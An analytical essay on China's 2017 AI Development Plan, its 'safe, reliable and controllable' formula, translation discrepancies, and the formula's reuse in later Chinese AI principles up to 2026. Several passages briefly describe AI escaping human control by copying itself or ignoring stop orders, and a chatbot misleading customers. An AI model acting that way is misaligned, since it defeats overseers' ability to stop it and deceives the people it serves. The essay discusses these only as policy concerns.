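# China's 2017 AI Development Plan and the Goal of "Safe, Reliable and Controllable" AI

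## The 2017 plan and what it says about risk

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), in English the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. It is dated 8 July 2017 and numbered Guo Fa 2017 No. 35, and the government published it on 20 July. Nearly all of it concerns research, industry and the uses of AI. Near the beginning, however, the State Council commits to making AI develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way. Later Chinese principles on AI used versions of that phrase.

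### A notice to officials

The State Council is China's cabinet, made up of the premier, the vice premiers, the ministers and a few other senior officials. According to the Library of Congress's *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020), the constitution makes it the country's highest administrative body and lets it enact "administrative regulations", which have the force of law and which the premier normally signs into effect by decree. The State Council issued the plan less formally, as an attachment to a notice (通知) to the provincial governments, the ministries and the institutions directly under the council. The notice is a single sentence asking them to implement the plan conscientiously.

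Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, separates legislative documents (laws, State Council regulations, and the rules of ministries and local governments) from non-legislative ones, which fall outside China's Legislation Law. The plan is non-legislative. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), lists its type as "Government policy". The plan contains instructions for ministries and provinces, but a company cannot break it because it contains no enforceable duties or penalties for companies.

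Government bodies that receive such instructions usually follow them by writing plans of their own. In December 2017 the industry ministry produced a three-year action plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several documents filling in parts of the State Council's plan. The Ministry of Education's *高等学校人工智能创新行动计划* (2018), an action plan for universities, cites Guo Fa 2017 No. 35 in its opening line as the reason it was written, and makes the same request for conscientious implementation to the provincial education departments.

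At a briefing on 21 July 2017, Li Meng, vice minister of science and technology, said the plan began with a proposal from a group of senior academicians in July 2016 (State Council Information Office, 2017). His ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then wrote it under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts taking part. Foreign events also influenced the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on it spoke of a "Sputnik moment" after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

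The same ministry got the job of carrying out the plan. Part VI gives overall coordination to a "leading small group", a committee of senior officials, for science and technology reform. It gives the daily work to a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology and calls for annual and mid-term evaluations. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) describes the office as a body of the ministry and 15 other agencies, including three Chinese military organisations. An advisory committee followed in November 2017. Triolo and Goodrich list 27 members, mostly engineers and computer scientists, along with people from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other companies. One member's listed field is cybersecurity, and no member's is law or ethics.

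### Six parts, mostly about development

Part I describes the strategic situation, and Part II sets out the guiding ideology, principles, goals and overall deployment. Part III, by far the longest, lists tasks in research, product development, talent programmes and infrastructure. Part IV covers funding and research bases. Part V, titled "guarantee measures", covers law, ethics, standards, safety supervision and job training, and Part VI covers organisation. The analyst Matt Sheehan counted 530 English words in the section on strategic objectives and 6,704 in the list of tasks (*How China’s Massive AI Plan Actually Works*, MacroPolo, 2018).

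The plan's main aim is for China to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and become what is usually translated as "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese word 主要 can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major center" is a possible and less alarming reading. The plan also calls for using AI to raise productivity in manufacturing, farming, logistics and finance, to give the police products that combine video analysis and biometric identification, and to help the armed forces with command decisions, war-gaming and equipment.

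Safety is a small part of these tasks. The plan lists five basic platforms, including one with methods and tools for testing the security of algorithms. Others cover open-source software and support for autonomous vehicles.

### The sentence that contains the formula

The formula occurs once, in the fifth paragraph of Part I. The four paragraphs before it present AI as a new stage of technology, a focus of international competition, an engine of growth and an opportunity for public services. The fifth turns to uncertainty. AI, the State Council writes, is a disruptive technology that may

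- change the structure of employment,
- deliver a shock to law and social ethics,
- violate personal privacy, and
- challenge the norms of international relations.

The list is open-ended and ends with "and other problems". The plan adds that the effects will reach government administration, economic security, social stability and global governance. One paragraph earlier, it calls AI's role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. So the government expects the same technology to both protect and disturb social order.

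The sentence that sets out the goal opens with a subordinate clause, "while vigorously developing AI" (在大力发展人工智能的同时). It then requires officials to take the possible safety risks very seriously, strengthen early prevention and guidance, reduce risk as far as possible, and ensure that AI develops safely, reliably and controllably.

Development comes first in the sentence, and the State Council takes it as settled. Safety is to be secured at the same time (同时), and nothing in the sentence requires development to wait for it. There is no test that a system must pass and no level of risk at which work should stop. The duty is still a serious one, since the verb is "ensure" (确保) and risk must be reduced to the greatest possible extent, but it concerns how development should proceed.

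A shorter phrase, "secure and controllable" (安全可控), appears twice. Part II(4) sets out ambitions for China to be ahead in theory, occupy the commanding heights in technology, and have secure and controllable applications. The phrase there applies only to applications.

Part V(4), on safety supervision and assessment, is more demanding. Officials are to focus in the near term on AI's effect on employment and in the long term on its effect on social ethics, and to keep AI development within a secure and controllable range, a phrase that here sets a limit. The plan calls for a monitoring and early-warning mechanism, test methods, safety certification, accountability for design, supervision of use, and tougher punishment for data abuse and privacy violations, but it leaves the design of all these measures to others.

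Even the passages on law lean towards development. Part V(1), headed "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI", calls for quick work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. The stated purpose is to lay a legal foundation for the rapid use of new technology.

Part V(1) also contains the plan's closest reference to machines turning on people, a single mention of "robot alienation" (机器人异化). 异化 is the Chinese word for alienation in Marx's sense, in which things people have made come to dominate them, so a reader might take the phrase to mean robots that escape human control. The plan does not define the phrase. It appears in a sentence about global cooperation, alongside safety supervision, as a shared international problem that needs more study, and it is not part of the supervisory system in Part V(4).

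### What the English translation leaves out

Most English quotations above come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina, then based at the think tank New America, is a project that translates and analyses Chinese digital policy. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania. They published the translation on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the Chinese text came out, and invited corrections. Ding refers readers to it for the full text, but it differs from the Chinese in several places, some of which bear directly on risk.

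The first is in the guiding ideology in Part II(1), the long sentence of political principles that governs everything after it. The Chinese contains the clause 前瞻应对风险挑战, "respond to risks and challenges with foresight". The translation omits it, so someone who reads only the English will conclude that the guiding ideology doesn't mention risk. The translation also reverses the next clause. The Chinese speaks of an AI transformation centred on humanity's sustainable development, while the English makes the transformation itself "the center of humanity's sustainable development".

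In the list of risks in Part I, the translation has "impact on legal and social theories" where the Chinese has a shock to law and social ethics. The translators probably confused 伦理 (*lunli*, ethics) with 理论 (*lilun*, theory), and the same substitution occurs in Part VI(4). Jobs and ethics are the first two risks in Part I, and both return in Part V(4), jobs as the near-term concern and ethics as the long-term one. The translation does have "social ethics" there, but because of the earlier error, an English reader can't tell that Part I already named this risk.

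The third departure concerns responsibility. In Part V(1), the State Council asks for research to clarify 人工智能法律主体, AI's legal subject, and the related rights, obligations and responsibilities. A legal subject is whoever can hold rights and bear duties in law. DigiChina translates the term as "the main body of AI", which means very little in English, so English readers miss one of the plan's harder legal questions, which is who is responsible when an AI system does harm. The Chinese wording even leaves open whether the subject might be the AI system itself.

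DigiChina's English translation also loses two smaller details. In Part V(4), the Chinese text tells officials to regulate (规制) AI's development so that it stays within a secure and controllable range. The English says only that development "falls" within that range, without mentioning that anyone regulates it. The translation also omits the covering notice, which asks for the plan to be implemented. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs includes the notice in its version, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). DigiChina's translation keeps the formula and most of Part V, but it looks somewhat less concerned with risk, and less like an instruction, than the document Chinese officials received.

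### Blueprint or wish list

In their introduction, the translators call the plan both a "blueprint" and an "aspirational document". Early readers, including the translators themselves, disagreed about how much it was of each. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, presents their views in separately authored parts. Creemers argued that the plan lacked the single clear objective of a moonshot and was instead "a Santa's list", with little indication of how to achieve anything on it except by spending. He thought some phrases were there only to avoid conflict between ministries. But he also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, since officials put real political capital into such a text and considerable resources would follow. Kania saw an extensive and detailed agenda with substantial funding behind it.

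Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, likewise found few concrete steps and explained that this is normal because the leadership uses central plans to tell lower-level officials what it cares about. Laskai and two of the translators, Triolo and Webster, also noted that the plan served the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry had been losing influence, and a national AI programme with an office inside it helped it recover some.

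Sheehan gives the best explanation of how a list of goals can spur action without setting out steps to reach them. State companies built China's high-speed railways to a central design. In AI, private companies had the expertise, so Beijing published what MacroPolo calls a "wish list" and let local officials hoping for promotion compete to fulfil it with subsidies, contracts and demonstration projects. Much of this activity was under way before July 2017. Ding points out that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier, and Triolo and Goodrich judged that the government was "riding a wave" of private development. They also noted that earlier national drives for the internet of things and big data seemed to have faded away.

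Looking back from 2025 in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan concluded that the 2017 plan had a material effect, with a surge of start-ups and a larger research base. Sheehan also granted that nobody can fully separate the policy's effect from the momentum that already existed.

This mechanism is weak for the passages on risk. Mayors can open an industrial park or buy face-recognition software and point to the result, but they have hardly anything to build for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. Triolo and Webster called the plan's attention to regulation, law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", which seems fair for 2017. But those passages needed central agencies to write rules. In an early 2018 survey of the field, Triolo and Goodrich expected the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency most concerned with AI law and standards, to have less influence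 over the industry's development than the ministries in charge of promoting it.

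## What "safe", "reliable" and "controllable" mean

The plan does not define "safe", "reliable" or "controllable", so the agencies that write rules under it have to decide what the words mean. The plan uses them to describe AI's development, not individual systems. Readers therefore have to infer the requirements for a particular system from other passages of the plan and from older Chinese policy, which had paired two of the words for years.

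### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English usually means protection from accidents, and "security", which usually means protection from deliberate attack. It also covers state security and social stability, and the plan uses it in all these senses.

The State Council means protection from accidents when it asks for safety rules for robots and for AI that helps nuclear power stations run safely, and protection from attack when it asks for stronger cybersecurity (网络安全, literally "network *anquan*") in AI products. Part V(4) opens with AI's effect on national security and state secrets.

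Chinese law defines national security very broadly. Article 2 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2015) describes it as a condition in which the regime, sovereignty, territory, the people's welfare, and economic and social development are free from threats. Article 3 makes the people's security the purpose and political security the foundation. A May 2025 white paper from the State Council's information office has one heading that puts political security first and another on upholding the Communist Party's ruling position.

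One kind of *anquan* does not guarantee another. For example, officials could treat a chatbot as a threat to political security for giving an accurate account of a banned political subject, even if the chatbot injures nobody and has not been hacked.

DigiChina's English translation obscures how much this one word covers. It uses "safe" in the formula but "secure" in the shorter phrase 安全可控. One paragraph on robots has both "safe usage standards" and "security norms". The nuclear passage has "nuclear power security operations", which suggests guarding the plants, and 安全监管 is "safety supervision" in Part V(1) but "security supervision" in Part V(4). Someone reading only the English could easily conclude that the State Council had one policy for safety and another for security.

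The broad social meaning seems to be the main one in the formula. The paragraph is mostly about social risks, such as those to jobs and privacy, and the risks listed just before the formula do not include malfunctions or hacking. The plan discusses those dangers later, in the passages on vehicles, robots and cybersecurity, so the formula probably covers them too.

### "Reliable", a word the plan hardly uses

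In engineering, a reliable system performs as specified, under stated conditions, for a stated period. A brake is reliable if it keeps stopping the car within the specified distance, on the surfaces and in the temperatures it was designed for. A machine can therefore be reliable and still do the wrong thing if its specification is bad.

The definition also assumes that someone can write the conditions down, which is hard for software that learns from data. A vision system that learned from pictures of clear roads may fail in fog, and nobody can list every question people will ask a chatbot.

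Outside the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", the State Council's plan uses the word 可靠 ("reliable") only once, in a passage on the internet of things that calls for highly reliable sensors and chips, which is a matter of ordinary hardware engineering. Other passages cover related ideas. The plan's principles for technical standards include "availability" (可用性), and Part V(4) calls for ways to test AI products for uncertainty, interpretability and "key performance". Part III calls for research on AI that generalises well, or works on cases unlike those it learned from. An assessor could base a reliability test on these provisions, but would have to choose the conditions and the acceptable rate of failure, because the plan specifies neither.

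### Three meanings of "controllable"

*Kekong* (可控) combines a character meaning "can be" with one meaning "control". It describes something as controllable but doesn't specify by whom. Applied to AI, it can mean at least three things.

The most literal meaning of "controllable" is that people can direct a system while it is running, and stop it. The plan gives some support to this meaning, since it funds research on systems with a human "in the loop" and calls for ways to handle emergencies in complex AI settings. It does not require an off switch or a manual override.

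*Kekong* can also mean state control, with the authorities able to regulate what companies build and how people use it. This reading best fits the grammar of Part V(4), which requires officials to keep the development of AI, rather than a particular machine, within a secure and controllable range.

Finally, the word can mean technological independence. A country has this if no foreign company or government can spy on its systems, tamper with them or cut off the supply of parts.

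Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes a similar point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on AI. She writes that controllability has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, but that what officials mean by control "can vary widely". Her examples are political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She distinguishes these from the danger that an AI system escapes human control, for which Xi used a different word, 失控 ("loss of control"). On her account, a Chinese document that calls for controllable AI isn't necessarily about that danger.

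*Kekong* is also easy to confuse with *guankong* (管控), "management and control", which authorities carry out. The plan uses *guankong* once, in the goal that China should have capabilities for safety assessment and for *guankong* by 2025. DigiChina's English translation uses "control" there and "controllable" in the formula, so the two terms look like the same idea.

The Chinese text of the National Security Law shows the difference. Under its section on crisis *guankong*, authorities activate emergency plans and take control measures. In a state of emergency or war, they may restrict citizens' rights. The measures must be proportionate to the danger, and the authorities must lift them once it has passed. These provisions concern the powers of officials, not the properties of a machine. A government could have complete legal power over an AI company and still be unable to stop a program that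 the company could no longer stop.

### Where "secure and controllable" came from

Technological independence is the least obvious of the three meanings to an English reader, but it has the longest record in Chinese policy. Graham Webster, one of the plan's translators, traced that record in The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), four months before the State Council issued the plan. The phrase "secure and controllable" was at least five years old by 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. By then, Chinese commentators were worried about eight American companies, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, whose products ran much of China's internet. A US congressional committee had raised a similar worry in 2012, warning that China could spy through equipment made by Huawei and ZTE.

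In September 2014 the phrase appeared in rules for the technology that banks buy. The rules required certain products to have intellectual property under Chinese control, a "controllable" supply chain and encryption certified by the Chinese government. Suppliers also had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015), 75 percent of the information technology in Chinese financial institutions was to be "secure and controllable" by 2019. The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization, and China soon announced that it would suspend them.

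The National Security Law followed on 1 July 2015 and made the idea national policy. Article 25 calls for 安全可控 ("security and controllability" in DigiChina's translation) in core network and information technologies, crucial infrastructure, and important information systems and data. Article 24 applies a related phrase, 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), to strategic high technology. According to Covington's *China Passes New National Security Law* (2015), the legislature replaced an earlier draft's demand for "self-owned intellectual property" with this less exact phrase.

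*Zizhu* (自主) is hard to translate. In Article 24, Covington translates it as "autonomous" and DigiChina as "indigenous". China Leadership Monitor lists "self-directed", "independent" and "indigenous" as competing translations in the slogan "*zizhu* innovation". In writing about AI, *zizhu* is also the normal word for describing a machine that acts on its own. The plan uses it in both senses, for autonomous unmanned systems and for a self-driving platform that is China's own. Someone who saw 自主可控 in a text about robots could reasonably take it to mean "autonomous but controllable".

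The plan never uses 自主可控, and it applies 安全可控 only to AI applications and AI development. This wording and the surrounding paragraph, which is about social and legal risks, both count against reading the formula as a demand for Chinese-made technology. But an official who read the plan in July 2017 would have known the older meaning well. Five months earlier, the Cyberspace Administration had published draft rules for security reviews of technology products, with "security and controllability" as the basic test. The law firm Hunton pointed out that the draft did not say exactly what a product had to do to pass.

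Foreign technology can also count as "controllable". According to Brookings' *China as a “Cyber Great Power”* (2021), Xi has argued for adopting foreign technology only if it is "controllable", which implies that some of it can be. The Standardization Administration of China's *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (September 2018), a national standard, gives the most precise definition, which is based on the user's control. The supplier must not take the user's data or operate the product remotely without permission. It also must not exploit the user's dependence, for instance by forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply. A foreign company could meet all these conditions in principle, but the last would be harder to guarantee if its own government could order it to stop selling.

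### Four test cases

A self-driving car might be safe and reliable but give the person behind the wheel no way to override it. The driver does not control the car, but the manufacturer may be able to stop it remotely, and a regulator can order it off the road. Whether the car is controllable therefore depends on who is supposed to be in control. The plan funds both "human-machine joint driving", in which a person and a system share the task, and fully automatic driving, so it does not settle who that should be. An override can also make a car more dangerous, because a startled driver may grab the wheel and cause a crash that the system would have avoided. The formula gives no guidance on whether safety or control should take priority.

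An AI system that always obeys can fail in the opposite way. Suppose its owner tells it to empty strangers' bank accounts, and it does so without a mistake and would stop if told to. It is reliable and under human control. Only the word "safe" excludes it, and only if *anquan* includes the strangers' safety. The state can at least punish a thief. If a government body gives a harmful order, however, human control and state control are both intact, and only "safe" could rule it out. That is a weak protection, because *anquan* also refers to the security of the government.

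Open release raises a different problem because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does, can run a copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nobody can switch off every copy, only their own. Even if the developer's tests found that the original model behaved well, those results don't cover modified copies. The state can control a model before its release but has hardly any control afterwards, especially over copies abroad.

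An open model is very good for technological independence, though, because its users no longer depend on the supplier to keep it running. The plan makes "open-source and open" one of its four basic principles, so it encourages the kind of release that is hardest to control later. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in the 2026 DigiChina forum that the risks of open release grow as models become more powerful. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, which makes sense if the state loses firm control of a model once it is released.

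The fourth case is a well-behaved model that runs only on imported chips. Its operators can stop it, it passes its tests, and the authorities can regulate it like any other product. It fails only on technological independence. If a foreign government banned further chip sales, the installed chips would normally keep working, but the model's owners might be unable to replace broken ones or add more. The plan lists high-end chips among China's weaknesses. Someone worried about runaway AI would consider this dependence irrelevant to whether the model is controllable, but under the older technology policy it could be the main problem. Conversely, a model that Chinese engineers built entirely from Chinese parts could still fail to stop when instructed.

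### Whose control, and for what purpose

The obedient system points to a more general objection, which is that the formula is incomplete as a target for advanced AI. The argument goes like this:

1. A system is controllable only if some person or institution can control it.
2. A controllable system will serve whatever aim its controller gives it.
3. The formula names neither a controller nor an aim.
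4. The more capable an AI system is, the more the outcome depends on who controls it and what they want.
5. An advanced system could therefore satisfy the formula and still bring about a very bad outcome.

The first premise follows from the meaning of the word. The second needs a qualification because a system must also be safe, which rules out some aims. But safety only requires avoiding harm, and two equally harmless systems can have different aims, such as serving the public or making their owner rich. The third premise is true of the phrase itself.

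The fourth is the most open to dispute because it is a claim about how the world works. At present, a harmful order usually needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or report it. A very capable AI system could do those people's work, which would remove this unplanned check. It is uncertain how capable the system would have to be. But the State Council can't easily dismiss the question as science fiction, because Part III of the plan sets a research goal of combined human and machine intelligence that approaches or exceeds the human level.

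A defender of the plan can reply that ethical norms and law were meant to cover what the three words leave out. Part V(1) calls for both, along with a system for tracing responsibility, a code of conduct for AI product designers, and a "multi-level" structure for ethical judgment. Part II sets out aims, including better public welfare and sustainable development for humanity.

Other Chinese laws go further and name the Communist Party as the authority. The National Security Law puts national security work under the Party's leadership. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025, does the same for cybersecurity, according to the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Article 7, in the same translation, the state promotes "socialist core values", the official list of national, social and personal virtues.

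This reply explains who has the final say. In Chinese law it is the state under Party leadership, and a Chinese official would hardly need the formula to repeat that. The reply is less complete for individual systems, where someone must decide whether a driver, an owner or a developer should have control. The plan leaves the related question of legal responsibility to research, which has not settled it. Samm Sacks of New America, writing in the same DigiChina forum, reports that speakers in Shanghai in July 2026 were still asking whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, should have legal status and liability.

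The reply is weaker on aims. The plan's list also includes economic growth, military strength, national security and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and the State Council doesn't say which takes priority when two conflict. Laws and ethical codes also apply to people and companies. The government can use them to direct what developers build and punish those who disobey, but someone still has to turn "public welfare" into instructions that a machine will follow in situations its designers did not foresee. The "multi-level" structure for ethical judgment may be a step towards that, but the plan lists it only as a research topic.

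The objection is strongest when the harmful order comes from the authority that the law puts in charge. The National Security Law bars officials from exceeding or abusing their powers and gives citizens a right to complain about unlawful acts. But it also places all national security work under a single Party leadership, so the bodies that would enforce these limits answer to the authority they are supposed to restrain. Neither the formula nor the law provides an independent check on that authority. People who trust the authority may still find the formula complete enough once law and ethics fill it in, but others will want such a check.

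## How the formula entered later Chinese principles

Between 2018 and 2026, Chinese leaders and official bodies repeated the formula, in whole or in part, in at least six major texts on AI. Most left its three words as vague as the State Council had. An expert committee twice tried to turn them into requirements for AI systems.

### The Politburo and an expert committee

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an outside expert lectures, and then the Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, speaks. The Party publishes an account afterwards, partly as a signal to lower officials. Xi told officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect national security and people's interests, and make sure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", in DigiChina's translation.

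The State Council had asked that AI *develop* safely, reliably and controllably, whereas Xi asked that AI *be* safe, reliable and controllable, which makes it easier to judge whether a particular system qualifies. He also added national security, which is not in the plan's sentence. He said separately in the speech that China must hold core AI technologies in its own hands, so he probably did not mean technological independence by "controllable".

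The next version came from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which published eight *Governance Principles* on 17 June 2019. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee. DigiChina lists six other members, from three universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the retailer JD.com and the face-recognition company Megvii. The *Governance Principles* addressed everyone involved in developing AI, not only officials.

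The preamble contains the formula, with the three words in the same order as in the plan. The notice announcing the principles orders them "safe, controllable, reliable", so evidently nobody was treating the phrase as a fixed legal term.

The fifth principle, headed "secure/safe and controllable" in DigiChina's English translation, is the most specific. The committee wanted AI systems to keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and gradually to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. In a traceable system, people can follow results back to their causes. The committee also asked for more robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone interferes with it. The principle ends with capabilities for safety assessment and *guankong*, so it covers the powers of the authorities as well as the properties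 of AI systems.

This wording is more useful to an engineer than "safe, reliable and controllable", because an engineer can check, for instance, whether a system keeps a log or how often it misreads distorted images. But because the committee wrote "continuously" and "gradually", developers don't have to reach a particular level by a particular date.

The eighth principle calls for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity ("society" in DigiChina's translation).

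### A right to leave and to suspend

*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, dated 25 September 2021, was the second text from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee. ("Specialist" and "expert" translate the same Chinese word.) The norms apply to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI, and "manage" includes making policy and supervising.

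The 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence do not use the full formula "safe, reliable and controllable". One of their six basic requirements is "controllability and trustworthiness", while *anquan* ("safety" or "security") appears in a separate requirement on privacy. Reliability appears in Article 12, where the committee also added "verifiable" and "predictable" to its 2019 list.

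The requirement on controllability gives people four things:

- full power to make their own decisions,
- the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides,
- the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and
- the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time.

The passage ends with the demand that AI always remain under human control. CSET's English translation has "terminate" in the last item, but the Chinese verb, 中止, normally means "suspend". The 2017 plan has no provision for stopping an AI system, so this item was an addition, and it is the clearest account of operational control in any of these texts.

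It is less clear who may use the switch. The committee gave these rights to "humans" (人类), not to users. Someone talking to a bank's chatbot can end the conversation, but presumably can't shut the chatbot down for every other customer. Later articles also seem to let users leave a service but reserve stopping it for operators or authorities. Under Article 16, suppliers should give users a simple way out of AI services. Under Article 17, they should be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law.

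The committee also addressed two questions that the plan had left open. Article 3 makes humans ultimately responsible, which rules out, as a matter of ethics, blaming the AI system itself. Article 7 partly addresses who constrains the people who control AI, by telling those who manage it to define the limits of their own power and not to misuse it against people's rights. But CSET noted when introducing its translation that the committee provided no means of enforcement and no punishments, so an official who ignored Article 7 would face no penalty under the norms.

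### A fourth word for foreign governments

In October 2023, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on all countries to make AI technologies "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Xi had told Chinese officials to "ensure" the first three qualities. The Chinese version of the initiative uses a weaker verb and asks other countries only to keep raising them, which makes sense because Beijing cannot instruct other governments.

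The fourth word, fairness (公平性), means here both that algorithms should not discriminate by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and that countries should be treated fairly. The ministry says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The same four qualities appear in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024).

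The initiative also repeats the 2021 demand that AI always remain under human control, without describing how people might lose that control.

### Loss of control as a risk

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addressed that possibility on 9 September 2024 in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*. The framework is a non-binding guide to AI risks and countermeasures for governments, companies, researchers and individuals. TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative.

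Version 1.0 treats loss of control as a remote danger. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) lists it last among indirect effects, after job losses, data centres' electricity use, and students' overreliance on AI. In extreme scenarios, AI might develop self-awareness beyond human control.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). The new version added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. It also warned, China Daily reported, that nobody can rule out AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free of human control.

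A program could escape human control without being self-aware, for example by copying itself to other computers or continuing a task after its operators told it to stop. The new principle made loss of control something to prevent in general, not just an extreme case at the end of a list. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It also described the Party's focus on "information content" as unwavering, so the newer concerns added to the older political one without replacing it.

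### Xi returns to three words

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi repeated the three-part phrase without adding fairness to it, though he also spoke of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction. He called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI noted that this was the first time Chinese leaders had called AI's risks "unprecedented". The account of the session also devotes a full paragraph to safety, which often gets only a sentence or two in such texts.

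At the session, Xi also separated two meanings of *kekong* ("controllable"). According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he applied 自主可控, the older phrase for technological independence, to chips and basic software. He used "safe, reliable and controllable" only in the passage on risk.

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech to foreign leaders and other guests, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He asked countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable", a "trusted tool" and "always under human control". When he discussed China's own policy, he used all three words of the formula.

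Readers of only the official English will miss this, because it has "safe, secure and controllable" where the Chinese text has "safe, reliable, controllable". The translators used two English words for *anquan* and left out "reliable". A year earlier, Beijing Review had kept all three terms in its English report on the Politburo session. In the 2026 translation, China also places "great emphasis on safety and security", whereas Xi said that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which is close to the State Council's position in 2017 that development and safety should advance together. Near the end, he asked for timely improvements to measures against loss of control (失控).

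Two days later, Xinhua published a commentary by four of its reporters on the speech. They wrote that "trusted" means ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and that this is not a way of shackling its development. Trustworthiness had been one quality on a longer list in 2019 and had appeared beside controllability in 2021, but the reporters used the formula to define it. This definition leaves out honesty unless "safe" covers deception. A sales chatbot could count as trusted if it ran without faults, obeyed its owner and physically harmed nobody, even if it misled every customer.

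### How much came from the plan

Before comparing explanations, it helps to see the Chinese wording side by side.

| Text | Main audience | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, July 2017 | Ministries and local governments | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable) |
| Politburo session, October 2018 | Officials | 安全、可靠、可控 |
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | Everyone involved in developing AI | 安全可靠可控 |
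| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | Those who manage, develop, supply or use AI | 可控可信 (controllable, trustworthy) |
| Global Initiative, October 2023 | All countries | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (adds fairness) |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Officials | 安全、可靠、可控 |
| Xi's speech, July 2026, on China's policy | Foreign leaders and guests | 安全、可靠、可控 |
| Xi's speech, July 2026, advice to the world | Foreign leaders and guests | 安全可控 (secure and controllable) |

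The resemblance is weaker evidence of the plan's influence than it looks, because "secure and controllable" is older than the plan and officials also used it outside AI. Xi's 2019 instruction for National Cybersecurity Week, included in Sichuan University's collection of his statements, called for equal weight on being secure and controllable and on open innovation. An AI industry alliance put the same pair into a draft pledge in May 2019, and DigiChina read this as a sign that the pledge fitted broader trends in Chinese digital governance. Older security vocabulary is therefore enough to explain the two-part phrase in Xi's 2026 advice. *People's Daily* was still using the phrase on 1 December 2026, in the title of an article on AI development.

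The last clause of the fifth principle of 2019, 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力 ("form AI safety assessment and *guankong* capabilities"), is identical to part of the plan's goal for 2025, apart from the date. A match this long is unlikely to be a coincidence. According to the notice announcing the principles, the office set up to carry out the plan also created the committee that drafted them. In 2021 the committee opened its norms by saying that they implement the plan and fill in the 2019 principles. Chinese agencies routinely cite a higher document in this way, so the opening alone would prove little about where the ideas came from. Together with the matching clause and the origin of the committee, it makes a strong case that the plan shaped both texts.

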